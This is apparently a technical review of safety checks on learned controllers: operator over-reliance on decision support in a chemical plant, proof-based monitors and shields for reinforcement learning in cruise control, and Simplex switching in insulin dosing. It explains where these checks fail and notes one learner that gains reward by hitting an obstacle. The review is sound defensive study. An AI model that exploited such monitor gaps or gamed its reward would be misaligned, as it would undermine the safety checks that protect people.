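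The team's later paper on this question, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and Amazu, 2025), uses an analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for another variable. A person's resting heart rate would be a natural choice for that variable.

### Two ways to measure awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. Operators need it because they are the last check on a wrong recommendation that has passed the gate.

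The researchers measured awareness in two ways. One was the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which participants rated themselves on ten items after each scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference on any item. But self-ratings are limited because people who have missed something important may not know it.

The second method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in its usual form tests awareness by asking a question while the work continues and the displays remain visible. The researcher records whether the answer is correct and how long it took. People who understand the situation, or at least know where to look, answer quickly, so a short time indicates good awareness.

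Participants answered three questions at different points in each scenario. The researchers label the questions monitoring, planning and intervention, and the SPAM index is the average of the three scores. They treat a higher score as better awareness, but do not explain in either results paper how they scored the answers. If the scores were response times, the result would mean the opposite.

The researchers interpret the results as showing that support lowered awareness. The supported group scored lower on monitoring, intervention and the overall index, with p-values that round to 0.00. The difference in planning was not significant (p = 0.14 and 0.09). The three significant differences are the strongest questionnaire results in the trial, and they would remain significant after a correction for testing four scores.

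Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute the drop to over-reliance. Participants who worked through the full procedures took longer but may have understood the plant better. Findings by Abbas and colleagues fit this explanation. Eye-tracking maps show that supported participants looked more at the suggestion than at the procedure, and they opened fewer of the diagrams of separate parts of the plant. Other explanations are possible. For example, a supported participant who had already dealt with the fault might have had less to say about it when asked.

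Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators work through the traditional procedures themselves when there is enough time, and use the support system when there is not.

### Why the papers disagree about awareness

In the abstract of the companion paper, Abbas and colleagues state the opposite, that the system increased situational awareness. They repeat this in the conclusion, citing the SART questionnaire among other evidence. Yet they warn of reduced awareness in the introduction, and report in the results and discussion that awareness was lower with support. The main conflict is therefore within the companion paper, whose detailed results agree with the SPAM result of Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

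One possible source of the confusion is the SART formula. The standard score combines the participant's understanding (*U*), the demands of the situation (*D*) and the attention available to meet them (*S*):

$$
\text{awareness}=U-(D-S)
$$

Abbas and colleagues instead print a formula that sets understanding equal to *D* − *S*. For a participant with *U* = 14, *D* = 12 and *S* = 16, the standard score is 18 and the printed formula gives −4. If demand rises to 15, the standard score falls to 15, but the printed formula's result rises to −1. The supported group's lower SART scores could therefore mean worse awareness under the standard formula or better awareness under the printed one. The texts don't specify which formula the researchers used.

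The abstract may also reflect comparisons within the supported group. Participants who stayed closer to the agent's values tended to have higher SPAM scores, as did those who accepted more suggestions. The supported group as a whole could still have a lower average than the unsupported group. For example, unsupported participants could average 8 points, while supported participants average 6 if they follow the advice closely and 4 if they don't.

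Abbas and colleagues also compared six supported participants in three pairs, each including one person who used both the suggested procedure and the exact value. That person had better awareness in all three pairs. Performance was less consistent. In one pair, the participant who relied on the suggested procedure but paid less attention to the exact value recovered faster and was more accurate. The researchers chose these six by their patterns of attention, so the comparison is mainly useful for suggesting further study. The same applies to their observation that people with more industry experience preferred the written procedures. The most experienced of the six preferred them, while the least experienced relied on the AI suggestions.

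Averaging across scenarios is a less likely explanation. Abbas and colleagues scaled each measure from 0 to 1 within each scenario, then averaged the three scenarios to get one value per participant. This can hide differences between faults, but the lower awareness they report in their results section comes from the same averages.

### What participants thought of the exact value

At the end of the experiment, the supported participants rated how important the learned value was to the suggestion and whether it increased their trust. These were the only questions in the trial about the learned setpoint alone. Abbas and colleagues give no average for either rating in the text, only correlations with other measures. Participants who considered the value important tended to trust the system more and react faster, but also to see the system as extra work.

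Such correlations call for caution in a group of 25. Abbas and colleagues selected correlations stronger than 0.4, but two unrelated measures correlate this strongly about one time in twenty in a sample of that size. They then applied a stricter p-value threshold of 0.0019, which corresponds to about 26 tests, but correlating 26 measures with one another takes 325 tests. They also say the p-values come from a two-sample t-test, which compares the averages of two groups and does not test correlation.

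Trust ratings can be hard to interpret. One participant ignored the system's suggestions and failed to recover the plant, but gave the system a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant believed they would have done better by following the suggestions. If so, the rating reflects regret about the outcome more than reliance on the system during the task.

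### Deviation from the advice and worse results

Abbas and colleagues found that supported participants who deviated further from the agent's values reacted and recovered more slowly and were less accurate. The researchers assume these values were optimal, partly because larger deviations went with worse consequences, but the correlations they list for deviation do not include the measure of consequences for the plant.

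Even a strong correlation would not support the assumption, because slow participants deviate more from almost any sensible advice. Suppose two people face a ten-minute fault in which the nitrogen flow starts at zero. One sets the flow to 5 after one minute, the other after four minutes. If the agent recommends 5.6 throughout, their average deviations are 1.1 and 2.6. If it recommends 6.5, the deviations are 2.0 and 3.5. The slower person deviates by 1.5 more in both cases and probably recovers later, so the correlation appears whether or not 5.6 is better than 6.5.

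Abbas and colleagues also ran the trained agents in the simulator and showed that the agents' values bring the tank pressure and the reactor temperature back towards normal. This is better evidence because it tests the values directly, but it shows only that they work. To show that they are optimal, or at least better than the middle of the diagram's range, the researchers would have to try several values on the same fault and compare the results.

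### The missing interval-only group

The suggestion box combined an early warning, a diagnosis, a shortened procedure and a setpoint, and any of these could have made participants faster or less attentive. Comparing the box with no support cannot separate their effects.

The two groups were part of a larger experiment with 92 participants in four groups, none of which received the diagram's advice without the learned value. According to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the groups differed in whether the system prioritised alarms, whether procedures were on paper or on screen, and whether participants had the AI recommendations.

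A better design would include these groups:

| Group | Diagnosis and procedure | Setpoint advice |
|---|---|---|
| No support | No | None |
| Interval only | Yes | Always the range |
| Gated value | Yes | The learned value if it lies in the range, otherwise the range |
| Ungated value | Yes | Always the learned value |

Comparing the interval-only group with the gated group would show what the exact number adds. Comparing the gated and ungated groups would show what the gate adds, but only if the agent sometimes proposes a value outside the interval. If it rarely does, the researchers would have to plant such values, for example a nitrogen flow of 1 when the interval is 4 to 7.

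The groups would also have to be larger. With 23 and 25 participants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Showing people "4 to 7" instead of "5.6" probably has a smaller effect than giving them a support system when they had none. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a study needs about 64 people per group.

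To measure over-reliance directly, the researchers could also include a scenario in which the diagram's diagnosis is wrong and the learned value falls inside the wrong range. Only an operator who was still watching the plant could catch the mistake. The published accounts describe no such planted error, so the lower SPAM scores are a warning sign but do not show how many operators would follow bad advice. Records of operators' behaviour might help identify those at risk. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on the plant's readings, alarms and participants' actions, and report that it predicted failure in the third scenario with 95.8% accuracy. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether data on operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms.

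## Allowed actions derived from a proved model in adaptive cruise control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) derives the allowed actions from a computer-checked mathematical proof, whereas experts set the range from 4 to 7 in the formaldehyde plant without one. Its method, Justified Speculative Control, restricts a learned controller to actions the proof covers, as long as the system matches the proof's assumptions. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car in front.

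### From a moving car to a proof

The proof needs a precise description of both the software and the car. Fulton and Platzer write this description as a hybrid program, which combines decisions made at separate moments with motion that continues between them. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the program repeats two steps any number of times:

1. The controller picks an acceleration. Full braking is always an option. Any other value is an option only if the car is far enough from the obstacle.
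2. The car moves for at most *T* seconds, following differential equations that link its position, speed and acceleration.

The safety claim is a single formula:

$$
\text{init}\rightarrow[(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^{*}]\ \text{safe}
$$

Here *init* is a condition on the starting state, *ctrl* is the controller's choice, *plant* is the car's motion, and the star stands for any number of repetitions. The formula means that the car never hits the obstacle if it starts far enough away to stop in time, whichever options the controller picks and however long the car drives.

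Developers prove such formulas with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs. No algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, so developers combine manual work with automation, as Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018). The central step is to find a loop invariant, a condition that describes an invariant safe set. For the car, the distance to the obstacle must be at least the stopping distance under full braking.

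Because *ctrl* does not specify which of its options to choose, the proof covers every controller that chooses only from them, including a neural network that nobody has analysed. The proof does not show which safe option is the most efficient, so reinforcement learning is still useful for choosing among them.

### The braking distance

Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v*, full braking slows it at a rate *B*, and the controller decides every *T* seconds. If the controller picks acceleration *a* for one step and brakes fully afterwards, the distance *d* to the obstacle has to cover both phases:

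$$
d \ \ge\ vT+\frac{aT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}
$$

The first two terms are the distance covered during the step, and the last is the stopping distance from the new speed. Multiplying out gives the form that Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) use in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, apart from a margin they add for camera errors:

$$
d \ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2B}+\left(\frac{a}{B}+1\right)\left(\frac{aT^2}{2}+Tv\right)
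$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.5 seconds, the required distances are:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Covered in the step (m) | New speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 9.375 | 17.5 | 30.625 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 21 | 44.1 | 54.35 |

At 50 metres, the allowed interval runs from −5 to 0 m/s², so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it accelerated at 2 m/s² from there, it would hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s, even if it braked fully from the next decision on. At 54.35 metres, the upper end of the interval rises to 2 m/s². At 45 metres, the car has to brake at about 2.4 m/s² or harder.

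Full braking remains available after every accepted action. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s with 54.35 metres left accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second. It reaches 21 m/s with 44.1 metres left, which is exactly its stopping distance, so only full braking now passes the test. After half a second of full braking, its speed is 18.5 m/s and it has 34.225 metres left, again exactly the stopping distance.

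The formula works only if the car is still moving at the end of the step. At 1 m/s, it gives a required distance of 0.15 metres for a deceleration of 3 m/s², so the test accepts that deceleration when the obstacle is 0.16 metres away. But the car stops after a third of a second and needs 0.167 metres to do so, so it hits the obstacle. Such cases need a separate test based on the plain stopping distance. The example in Hunt and colleagues' paper lacks this test, so a sound theorem prover could not prove it as printed. Their cruise-control experiment uses a different, previously verified model. A computer-checked proof is useful for catching errors like this one, which is easy to miss because the formula looks right and fails only in the last few centimetres.

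### The check on each action

ModelPlex, an algorithm in KeYmaera X, turns the verified program into a formula that the software can evaluate while the car is driving, with a proof that the formula is correct. The formula, which Fulton and Platzer call a controller monitor, takes the current state and a proposed action and returns true only if the program permits the action. It may also reject some actions that the program permits. In the example, the monitor does the arithmetic in the table.

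Justified Speculative Control applies this monitor to all the available actions before the learner chooses, so it masks disallowed actions rather than replacing them as the formaldehyde system does. Fulton and Platzer prove that, if the model is accurate, the learner never reaches an unsafe state during training. The result holds for any reinforcement-learning algorithm because it does not depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted actions. It also extends to the finished policy if the designer supplies a fallback known to be safe.

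The proof covers every instant between decisions as well as the decisions themselves, because the differential equations describe the whole motion. In the braking example, however, it rests on these assumptions:

- Full braking slows the car at 5 m/s² or more.
- The controller decides at least every half second.
- The measurements of speed and distance are exact.
- The obstacle stays where it is.
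- The running code evaluates the monitor's formula correctly.

### Comparing what happened with the model

The second check, the model monitor, tests whether the car moved as the equations predict. After the acceleration from 54.35 metres, the model predicts a speed of 21 m/s and a remaining distance of 44.1 metres. If the car measures 20.6 m/s instead, the model omits something, perhaps the slope of the road.

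Applied exactly, these equations would treat even the smallest measurement error as a mismatch. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer therefore add a bounded disturbance to the acceleration. With a bound of 0.5 m/s² in either direction, any speed from 20.75 to 21.25 m/s fits the model. The controller must then assume that the car may accelerate at 2.5 m/s² and brake at only 4.5 m/s², so the distance it needs before it may choose 2 m/s² rises to about 60.5 metres.

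The model monitor also detects a mismatch only after it has happened. Suppose rain has reduced full braking to 4 m/s². The car accelerates from 54.35 metres, as the controller monitor permits, and everything matches the predictions. The mismatch first appears after half a second of braking, when the speed is 19 m/s instead of 18.5. By then the car cannot stop in time, and it hits the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s.

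### Unverified actions when the model is wrong

As long as the last transition fits the model, Justified Speculative Control restricts the learner to actions that the controller monitor accepts. When a transition does not fit, the learner may take any action at the next step, which is the "speculative" part of the name.

Fulton and Platzer argue that only the proof justified the restriction, and the proof applies only if the model is accurate. Once an observation contradicts the model, the permitted actions are no longer known to be safe, and a forbidden action may be better. For example, if a car without anti-lock brakes brakes fully on a slippery road, its wheels lock and it slows at 3 m/s², while gentler braking would slow it at 4 m/s². If full braking is the only permitted action, the restriction prevents the learner from choosing the gentler braking that would stop the car sooner. Reinforcement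 learning can adapt to conditions that nobody modelled, so the researchers let the learner choose forbidden actions when observations contradict the model. In a refined version, they also reward the learner for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the observations, to steer the system back to states that the model describes.

When the car deviates from the model, safety is guaranteed only if the deviations have known bounds, as Fulton and Platzer concede in a footnote. The rule is also crude. A gust of wind that moves the car ten centimetres further than predicted frees the learner to accelerate towards the obstacle, just as brake failure would. The permitted actions are no longer proved safe, but it doesn't follow that an unrestricted learner will choose better ones. For a small mismatch, braking is still the sensible default.

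### The cruise-control experiments

The cruise control simulation has two cars and three actions: brake, accelerate, or keep the current relative speed. Fulton and Platzer describe the state by the distance between the cars and their relative speed, which they divide into discrete steps. The learner uses Q-learning, a basic algorithm that stores its Q-values in a table.

After training, they ran each learned policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. They counted how many starts led to a crash, to the follower losing the lead car, and to steady following. Each row adds up to 12,848 starts.

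| Training steps | Method | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as expected from the proof, but did less for driving quality. Fulton and Platzer's table shows more than five times as many fall-behind states with their method, although they write that it produced "significantly fewer". Most of the avoided crashes became cases of falling behind, which the safety property permits. Even after 100,000 steps, the car followed steadily from only 3.7% of the starts. Ordinary Q-learning did worse, at 0.6%, but it still crashed from 82% of the starts,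 so it had barely learned the task and is a weak baseline.

In a second experiment, the simulator violated the model by moving the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. Policies trained with the monitors crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starts after the three lengths of training, compared with more than 10,500 each time for ordinary Q-learning. A third experiment tested the reward for returning to modelled states. With the reward, the number of starts that led to a crash fell from 3 to 2 at a 5% disturbance rate, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. These are single counts with no measure of variation, so the differences could be due to chance.

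### Several candidate models

The disturbances in those experiments were isolated jolts, after which the model was accurate again. A lasting mismatch is harder to handle, and *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses it. The system starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors, and discards any candidate that an observation contradicts. The learner may take an action only if it passes the controller monitors of all the remaining candidates.

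Suppose the designers do not know whether full braking slows the car at 4 or 5 m/s², so the system uses a candidate model for each value. At 20 m/s and 54.35 metres from the obstacle, the 4 m/s² model requires the car to brake at about 2.2 m/s² or more, although the 5 m/s² model would allow it to accelerate at 2 m/s². After half a second of full braking, the models predict speeds of 18 and 17.5 m/s respectively. If the measured speed is 17.5 m/s, the system discards the 4 m/s² model, and the limit on acceleration rises. One version of the algorithm favours safe actions that help distinguish the models.

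The researchers compared this method with the 2018 one in a cruise-control task where an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration throughout each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the old one, and earned more reward. The result illustrates the objection to unverified actions. Because the model's error was lasting, the model monitor would probably keep detecting mismatches and leave the 2018 learner unrestricted much of the time.

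The new guarantee still requires one of the candidate models to be accurate. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so a translation error could have meant that the proof no longer applied to the running code. They point out that a verified compiler for such models can remove this risk.

### Camera input

These methods read speeds and positions directly from the simulator, but a real car has to infer them from its sensors. Hunt and colleagues add an object detector, a neural network that finds the positions of safety-relevant objects in an image. They trained it on synthetic images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. The controller monitor uses the detected positions, while the learner receives the whole image and can use details that affect the reward but not safety.

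When the monitor rejects an action, the system replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. Hunt and colleagues prefer this to a fixed substitute because the unpredictable result should teach the learner not to propose unsafe actions. They also prove that the replacement does not rule out the best safe policy, so an algorithm that would otherwise find the best policy can still find the best safe one.

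The safety proof assumes that every detected position is within a known distance of the true one, so the monitor subtracts a margin for this error from the measured distance. With a margin of one metre, the car 50 metres from the obstacle has to treat it as 49 metres away and brake at about 0.5 m/s², although exact measurements would let it hold its speed. The margin does not help if the detector misses the obstacle, because the monitor then has no distance to check. The 2020 method also has no model monitor to detect afterwards that something was wrong.

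Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". This is optimistic for the detector, because the proof requires the error bound to hold for every image the car encounters, and they don't prove that it does. Only the braking rule is verified, so the detector's accuracy still has to be tested.

The assumptions held well enough in the researchers' tests, which compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the safety check on four simple simulated tasks. In cruise control, PPO alone took 13,983 unsafe actions, while the version with the check took none and earned a higher final reward (967 compared with 529). In the other three tasks, PPO alone took between 3,733 and 7,500 unsafe actions, the checked version again took none, and the rewards were about equal. These figures are medians of at least four runs. In one task, the learner could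 earn extra reward by hitting an obstacle and cleaning up the mess, and the check prevented this.

### Limits that loosen as the system learns

A fixed model has to use worst-case values for unknown quantities, which makes the allowed interval narrow. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Justified Speculative Control and proves safety for a family of models. The proof contains bounds on the unknown quantities, and the system tightens them as it takes measurements. For example, if a car's brakes are known only to deliver at least 4 m/s², the car has to reserve 50 metres for stopping from 20 m/s. Once measurements raise the bound to 4.75 m/s², it has to reserve only about 42 metres.

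Noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The designers set a safety budget, which is the total chance of failure they will tolerate, and the system uses part of it each time it tightens a bound. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are. With a budget of one in ten million per episode, the total risk over 10,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand. The system must choose which measurements to use without looking at their values, and it must not reuse a measurement in a later step. Otherwise it could measure the brakes ten times, keep only the best reading and overestimate the braking power.

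Feng and colleagues compared three versions of each learner: one without a shield, one with the adaptive limits, and one with fixed limits. If the shield rejects an action, a fallback such as full braking replaces it.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive limits | Return, fixed limits | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
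| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

Neither shielded version crashed in any task, during training or afterwards. The adaptive limits recovered much of the return lost under the fixed limits, and shielding increased computing time in training by at most 15%. The runs were too short to confirm a risk as low as one in ten million. That figure depends on the proof, which assumes that the true system belongs to the modelled family and that the designers described the measurement noise correctly.

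*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same logic and theorem prover to the component that controls the vehicle's motion in Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars.

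## Handing control to a trusted baseline in insulin dosing

An insulin pump cannot take insulin back out of the body. After an overdose, it can only stop, while the insulin already under the skin keeps lowering the patient's blood glucose. A safety check therefore has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. Two research teams have built such checks for people with type 1 diabetes, who depend on injected insulin, and tested them on simulated patients. The check in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) switches the pump off when the learned controller proposes a dangerous dose. The check in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) simulates several courses of treatment and rescales the dose if none of them looks safe.

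### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the equipment while a simpler, trusted baseline controller stands by. A decision module checks each action the advanced controller proposes and hands control to the baseline if the action is too risky. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for this and similar ways of keeping an untrusted controller safe while it operates. The decision module works like the gate in the formaldehyde plant, except that after a rejection the advanced controller loses control for some time, not just for one action.

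Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the plant. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors. Lui Sha described the wider principle in 2001. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, summarises it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated normal flight controller with a secondary controller of an older design.

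### The forward switch

The baseline can guarantee safety only if it takes over in time. Phan and colleagues define its recoverable region, *R*, as the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe indefinitely. *R* is an invariant safe set, like those in the first section, defined for one particular controller. The forward switch to the baseline must happen whenever the learned controller's action would take the plant out of *R*.

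If the plant is predictable, the decision module can simulate one step and check whether the resulting state lies in *R*. Otherwise, it can compute every state that might follow and switch to the baseline if any lies outside *R*. A cruder method shrinks *R* by the greatest distance the state can move in one step and switches as soon as the current state leaves the smaller region. This needs no simulation, but it ignores the proposed action, so it also rejects harmless actions near the edge.

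### The reverse switch

In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed disabled until somebody turned it back on. Phan and colleagues add a reverse switch, which automatically returns control to the advanced controller. Their condition for returning control is stricter than the one for letting the advanced controller keep it, because otherwise control might keep switching back and forth.

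One version simulates the learned controller for *T* steps from the current state and returns control to it if none of its actions would trigger the forward switch. The other returns control once the state is far enough from the states where a forward switch would occur. The printed formula for the second version uses the distance to the farthest such state, but it should use the nearest, since a rover beside one obstacle is unsafe even if another obstacle is across the room.

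Phan and colleagues write that the choice of reverse condition, which determines when the learned controller regains control, does not affect safety. This holds only if the condition rules out an immediate forward switch to the baseline, as they require elsewhere in the paper, because the learned controller's first action after it regains control goes to the plant without a separate test.

### Retraining after a rejection

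While the baseline is in charge, the learned controller runs in shadow mode, proposing actions that do not reach the plant. The system simulates each proposal for one step. Proposals that would trigger the forward switch get a large fixed penalty, and the others get the ordinary performance reward. The learning algorithm updates the network with these examples at every step until the learned controller takes over again.

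Training the network on the baseline's actions instead would have taught it to imitate the baseline, so an insulin controller would have learned to keep the pump off. The researchers also found that retraining worked better when they kept the examples from the original training, added random noise to the proposals, and collected new examples even while the learned controller was in charge.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated rover that drives to a target among fixed obstacles. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the baseline takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and it returns control when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. After about 71,000 retraining updates, the researchers ran the learned controller without the baseline from 1,000 starting points. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action had fallen from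 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. When they instead continued the original training for another 3 million steps, 78 runs had an unrecoverable action and 879 reached the target.

### The artificial pancreas study

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control algorithm. Phan and colleagues simulated only basal insulin, the steady supply that a patient needs between meals. Their patient model has three equations:

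$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot G &= -p_1 G - p_2 I + p_3\\
\dot I &= -k_e I + \frac{k_a}{V_I}\,x\\
\dot x &= -k_a x + u
\end{aligned}
$$

The controller chooses the rate *u* at which the pump delivers insulin. The insulin first collects under the skin (*x*) and lowers glucose only after it passes into the blood (*I*). *G* is blood glucose minus the target of 7.8 mmol/L, and the other letters are constants that differ from patient to patient. The safe range is 4 to 11 mmol/L, or about 72 to 198 mg/dL.

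The baseline turns the pump off (*u* = 0). A state is recoverable if glucose never falls below 4 mmol/L once the pump is off. Control passes to the baseline (the forward switch) when a proposed dose would lead to an unrecoverable state. It returns to the learned controller when that controller's next ten simulated steps all pass the recoverability test.

The reward penalizes low glucose more than high glucose. A reading of 3 mmol/L, 4.8 below the target, scores −30.6, while a reading 4.8 above the target scores −16.4. The maximum score is 10.

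The researchers deliberately stopped the initial training early, after 107,000 steps, so that the controller would make mistakes. They then ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting states. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and never again after that. To see what the controller had learned, they tested it without the baseline from 1,000 starting states:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
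|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an unrecoverable state | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average length (maximum 500 steps) | 217 | 500 |
| Average return | 824 | 2,402 |

The return almost tripled, mainly because the runs lasted longer before reaching an unrecoverable state, which ended the test. The return per step rose from 3.8 to 4.8. Phan and colleagues report only 61 updates to the network, which does not fit their description of the method. If the network was updated at every step of baseline control, the 250 runs that switched to the baseline should have produced at least 250 updates.

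The study shows that retraining can repair a controller that was made to fail. It does not compare the result with an existing insulin algorithm or report how long glucose stayed in the safe range.

### What the baseline must guarantee

The Simplex guarantee requires the system to start in the recoverable region and the baseline to keep it there indefinitely. The decision module must also detect every action that would take the system out of that region, which requires an accurate model and a correct estimate of the current state.

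Switching off the pump meets the requirement only for low glucose. Without insulin, a type 1 patient's glucose climbs, so if high glucose also counted as unsafe, this baseline could not keep the patient safe indefinitely from any state. A version of Simplex that never returned control to the reinforcement-learning controller would prevent overdoses but eventually cause dangerously high glucose. Switching back is therefore medically necessary, regardless of its effect on performance.

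The study's decision module also uses the same equations that simulate the patient, and it knows *G*, *I* and *x* exactly. A real sensor measures only glucose, with some error, so the module would have to estimate how much insulin is still under the skin. If that estimate were too low, the module could allow an excessive dose.

Even with perfect information, the published test can accept an overdose. It simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise, and treats that moment as glucose's lowest point. The equation for glucose has no term for insulin still under the skin, so if glucose is already rising when the learned controller orders a large dose, it keeps rising at first, whatever the size of the dose. The simulation can then stop before the dose takes effect. This is likely when control returns to the learned controller, just after the baseline has had the pump off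 for a while. Continuing the simulation until the insulin has worn off fixes the problem.

### A glucose controller with a learned forecast

Huang and colleagues use no physiological equations. Their learned controller uses PPO, the algorithm from the camera experiments in the previous section, and sets the pump rate every five minutes from the past hour of glucose readings and doses. The patient does not have to announce meals or count carbohydrates. During training, a second neural network learns from the same data to predict glucose five minutes ahead.

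Once the root-mean-square error of these predictions falls below 15 mg/dL, the system starts model predictive control, a method that simulates several plans, carries out the first step of the best one, and then plans again:

1. The system simulates 30 trajectories of six steps, or 30 minutes. At each step, the learned controller proposes a dose, the second network predicts the glucose, and the prediction becomes the input for the next step.
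2. The system discards every trajectory in which the predicted glucose crosses a safety limit. This is the first restriction on the dose.
3. From the remaining trajectories, it picks the one with the highest total reward and delivers its first dose. The learned controller also trains on this choice.
4. If no trajectory remains, a safety limiter multiplies the learned controller's dose by a coefficient. This is the second restriction.

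The paper gives two versions of the safety limit. In one passage, a trajectory is unsafe if glucose falls below 54 mg/dL. In another, the limits are 70 and 250 mg/dL.

The limiter's coefficient depends on the current glucose *g_t*, the previous reading *g_{t−1}* and the time of day:

$$
c_f = c\cdot\frac{g_t}{112.517}\cdot\left(\frac{g_t}{g_{t-1}}\right)^2
$$

The researchers' risk index is zero at 112.517 mg/dL. The factor *c* is 0.8 in the evening and 0.6 after midnight to prevent low glucose during sleep. It is presumably 1 at other times. If glucose is below 54 mg/dL, the coefficient is zero.

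Despite its name, the limiter can increase a dose. When daytime glucose has risen from 170 to 180 mg/dL, the coefficient is about 1.8. An increase makes sense if the trajectories failed because glucose was heading above 250 mg/dL, but it is the wrong correction if they failed because a large earlier dose was about to cause low glucose. The formula doesn't account for which limit the trajectories crossed or how much insulin the patient has already received.

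A forecast error of 15 mg/dL is large relative to a limit of 54. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, the true value is below 54 about one time in six when the forecast is 69. Making six predictions in a row can add to the error. The 30-minute window is also short for insulin, which works for hours after an injection. Until the forecast is accurate enough to start the simulations, the learned controller has no check, even though this is when it has had the least training.

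### Results in simulated adults and children

The patients were 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated children in Simglucose, an open-source version of a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests. Each patient had a separate controller, trained for 400,000 steps, or nearly four years of simulated treatment. Huang and colleagues then simulated 100 days per patient and compared the full system with PPO alone and with basal-bolus treatment, a standard regimen that adds a calculated dose before each meal. Basal-bolus treatment had the advantage of using carbohydrate amounts provided in advance.

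| Patients | Method | Below 70 mg/dL (% of time) | 70–180 mg/dL | Above 250 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Basal-bolus | 0.95 | 69.85 | 5.01 |
| Adults | PPO alone | 1.43 | 69.97 | 2.85 |
| Adults | Full system | 1.62 | 72.51 | 1.63 |
| Children | Basal-bolus | 7.95 | 66.47 | 4.62 |
| Children | PPO alone | 3.51 | 53.17 | 17.93 |
| Children | Full system | 3.21 | 55.21 | 15.76 |

In adults, the full system kept glucose in the healthy range for about 2.5 percentage points more of the time than PPO alone. The gain came from less time with high glucose, while time below 70 mg/dL rose slightly. The adult percentages across all glucose ranges should total 100, but they add up to 103.5 for basal-bolus treatment and 98 for the full system. These errors are about as large as the improvement.

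In children, both learned systems kept glucose in range for much less of the time than basal-bolus treatment did, although they caused less low glucose. Huang and colleagues attribute this to children's more variable metabolism. They also write that the full system controlled glucose better than PPO in every patient, but in their table five of the 20 patients had a slightly lower reward with the full system.

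The comparison tests the simulated trajectories and the limiter together, so it does not show what the limiter contributes. A trial with the trajectories but without the limiter would separate their effects.

### One dose under both designs

Suppose a patient's glucose is 7.2 mmol/L (130 mg/dL), down from 7.5 five minutes ago, and insulin from an earlier dose is still under the skin. The learned controller proposes 0.1 units a minute. If the pump delivers this for one minute and then stops, glucose will reach a low of 3.9 mmol/L in 80 minutes. If the pump stops now, the low will be 4.1 mmol/L.

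In Phan and colleagues' design, the dose fails the check because 3.9 is below the limit of 4, and the pump stops. The dose can pass in Huang and colleagues' design because the low lies well outside the 30-minute window. The system can then reduce later doses, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered.

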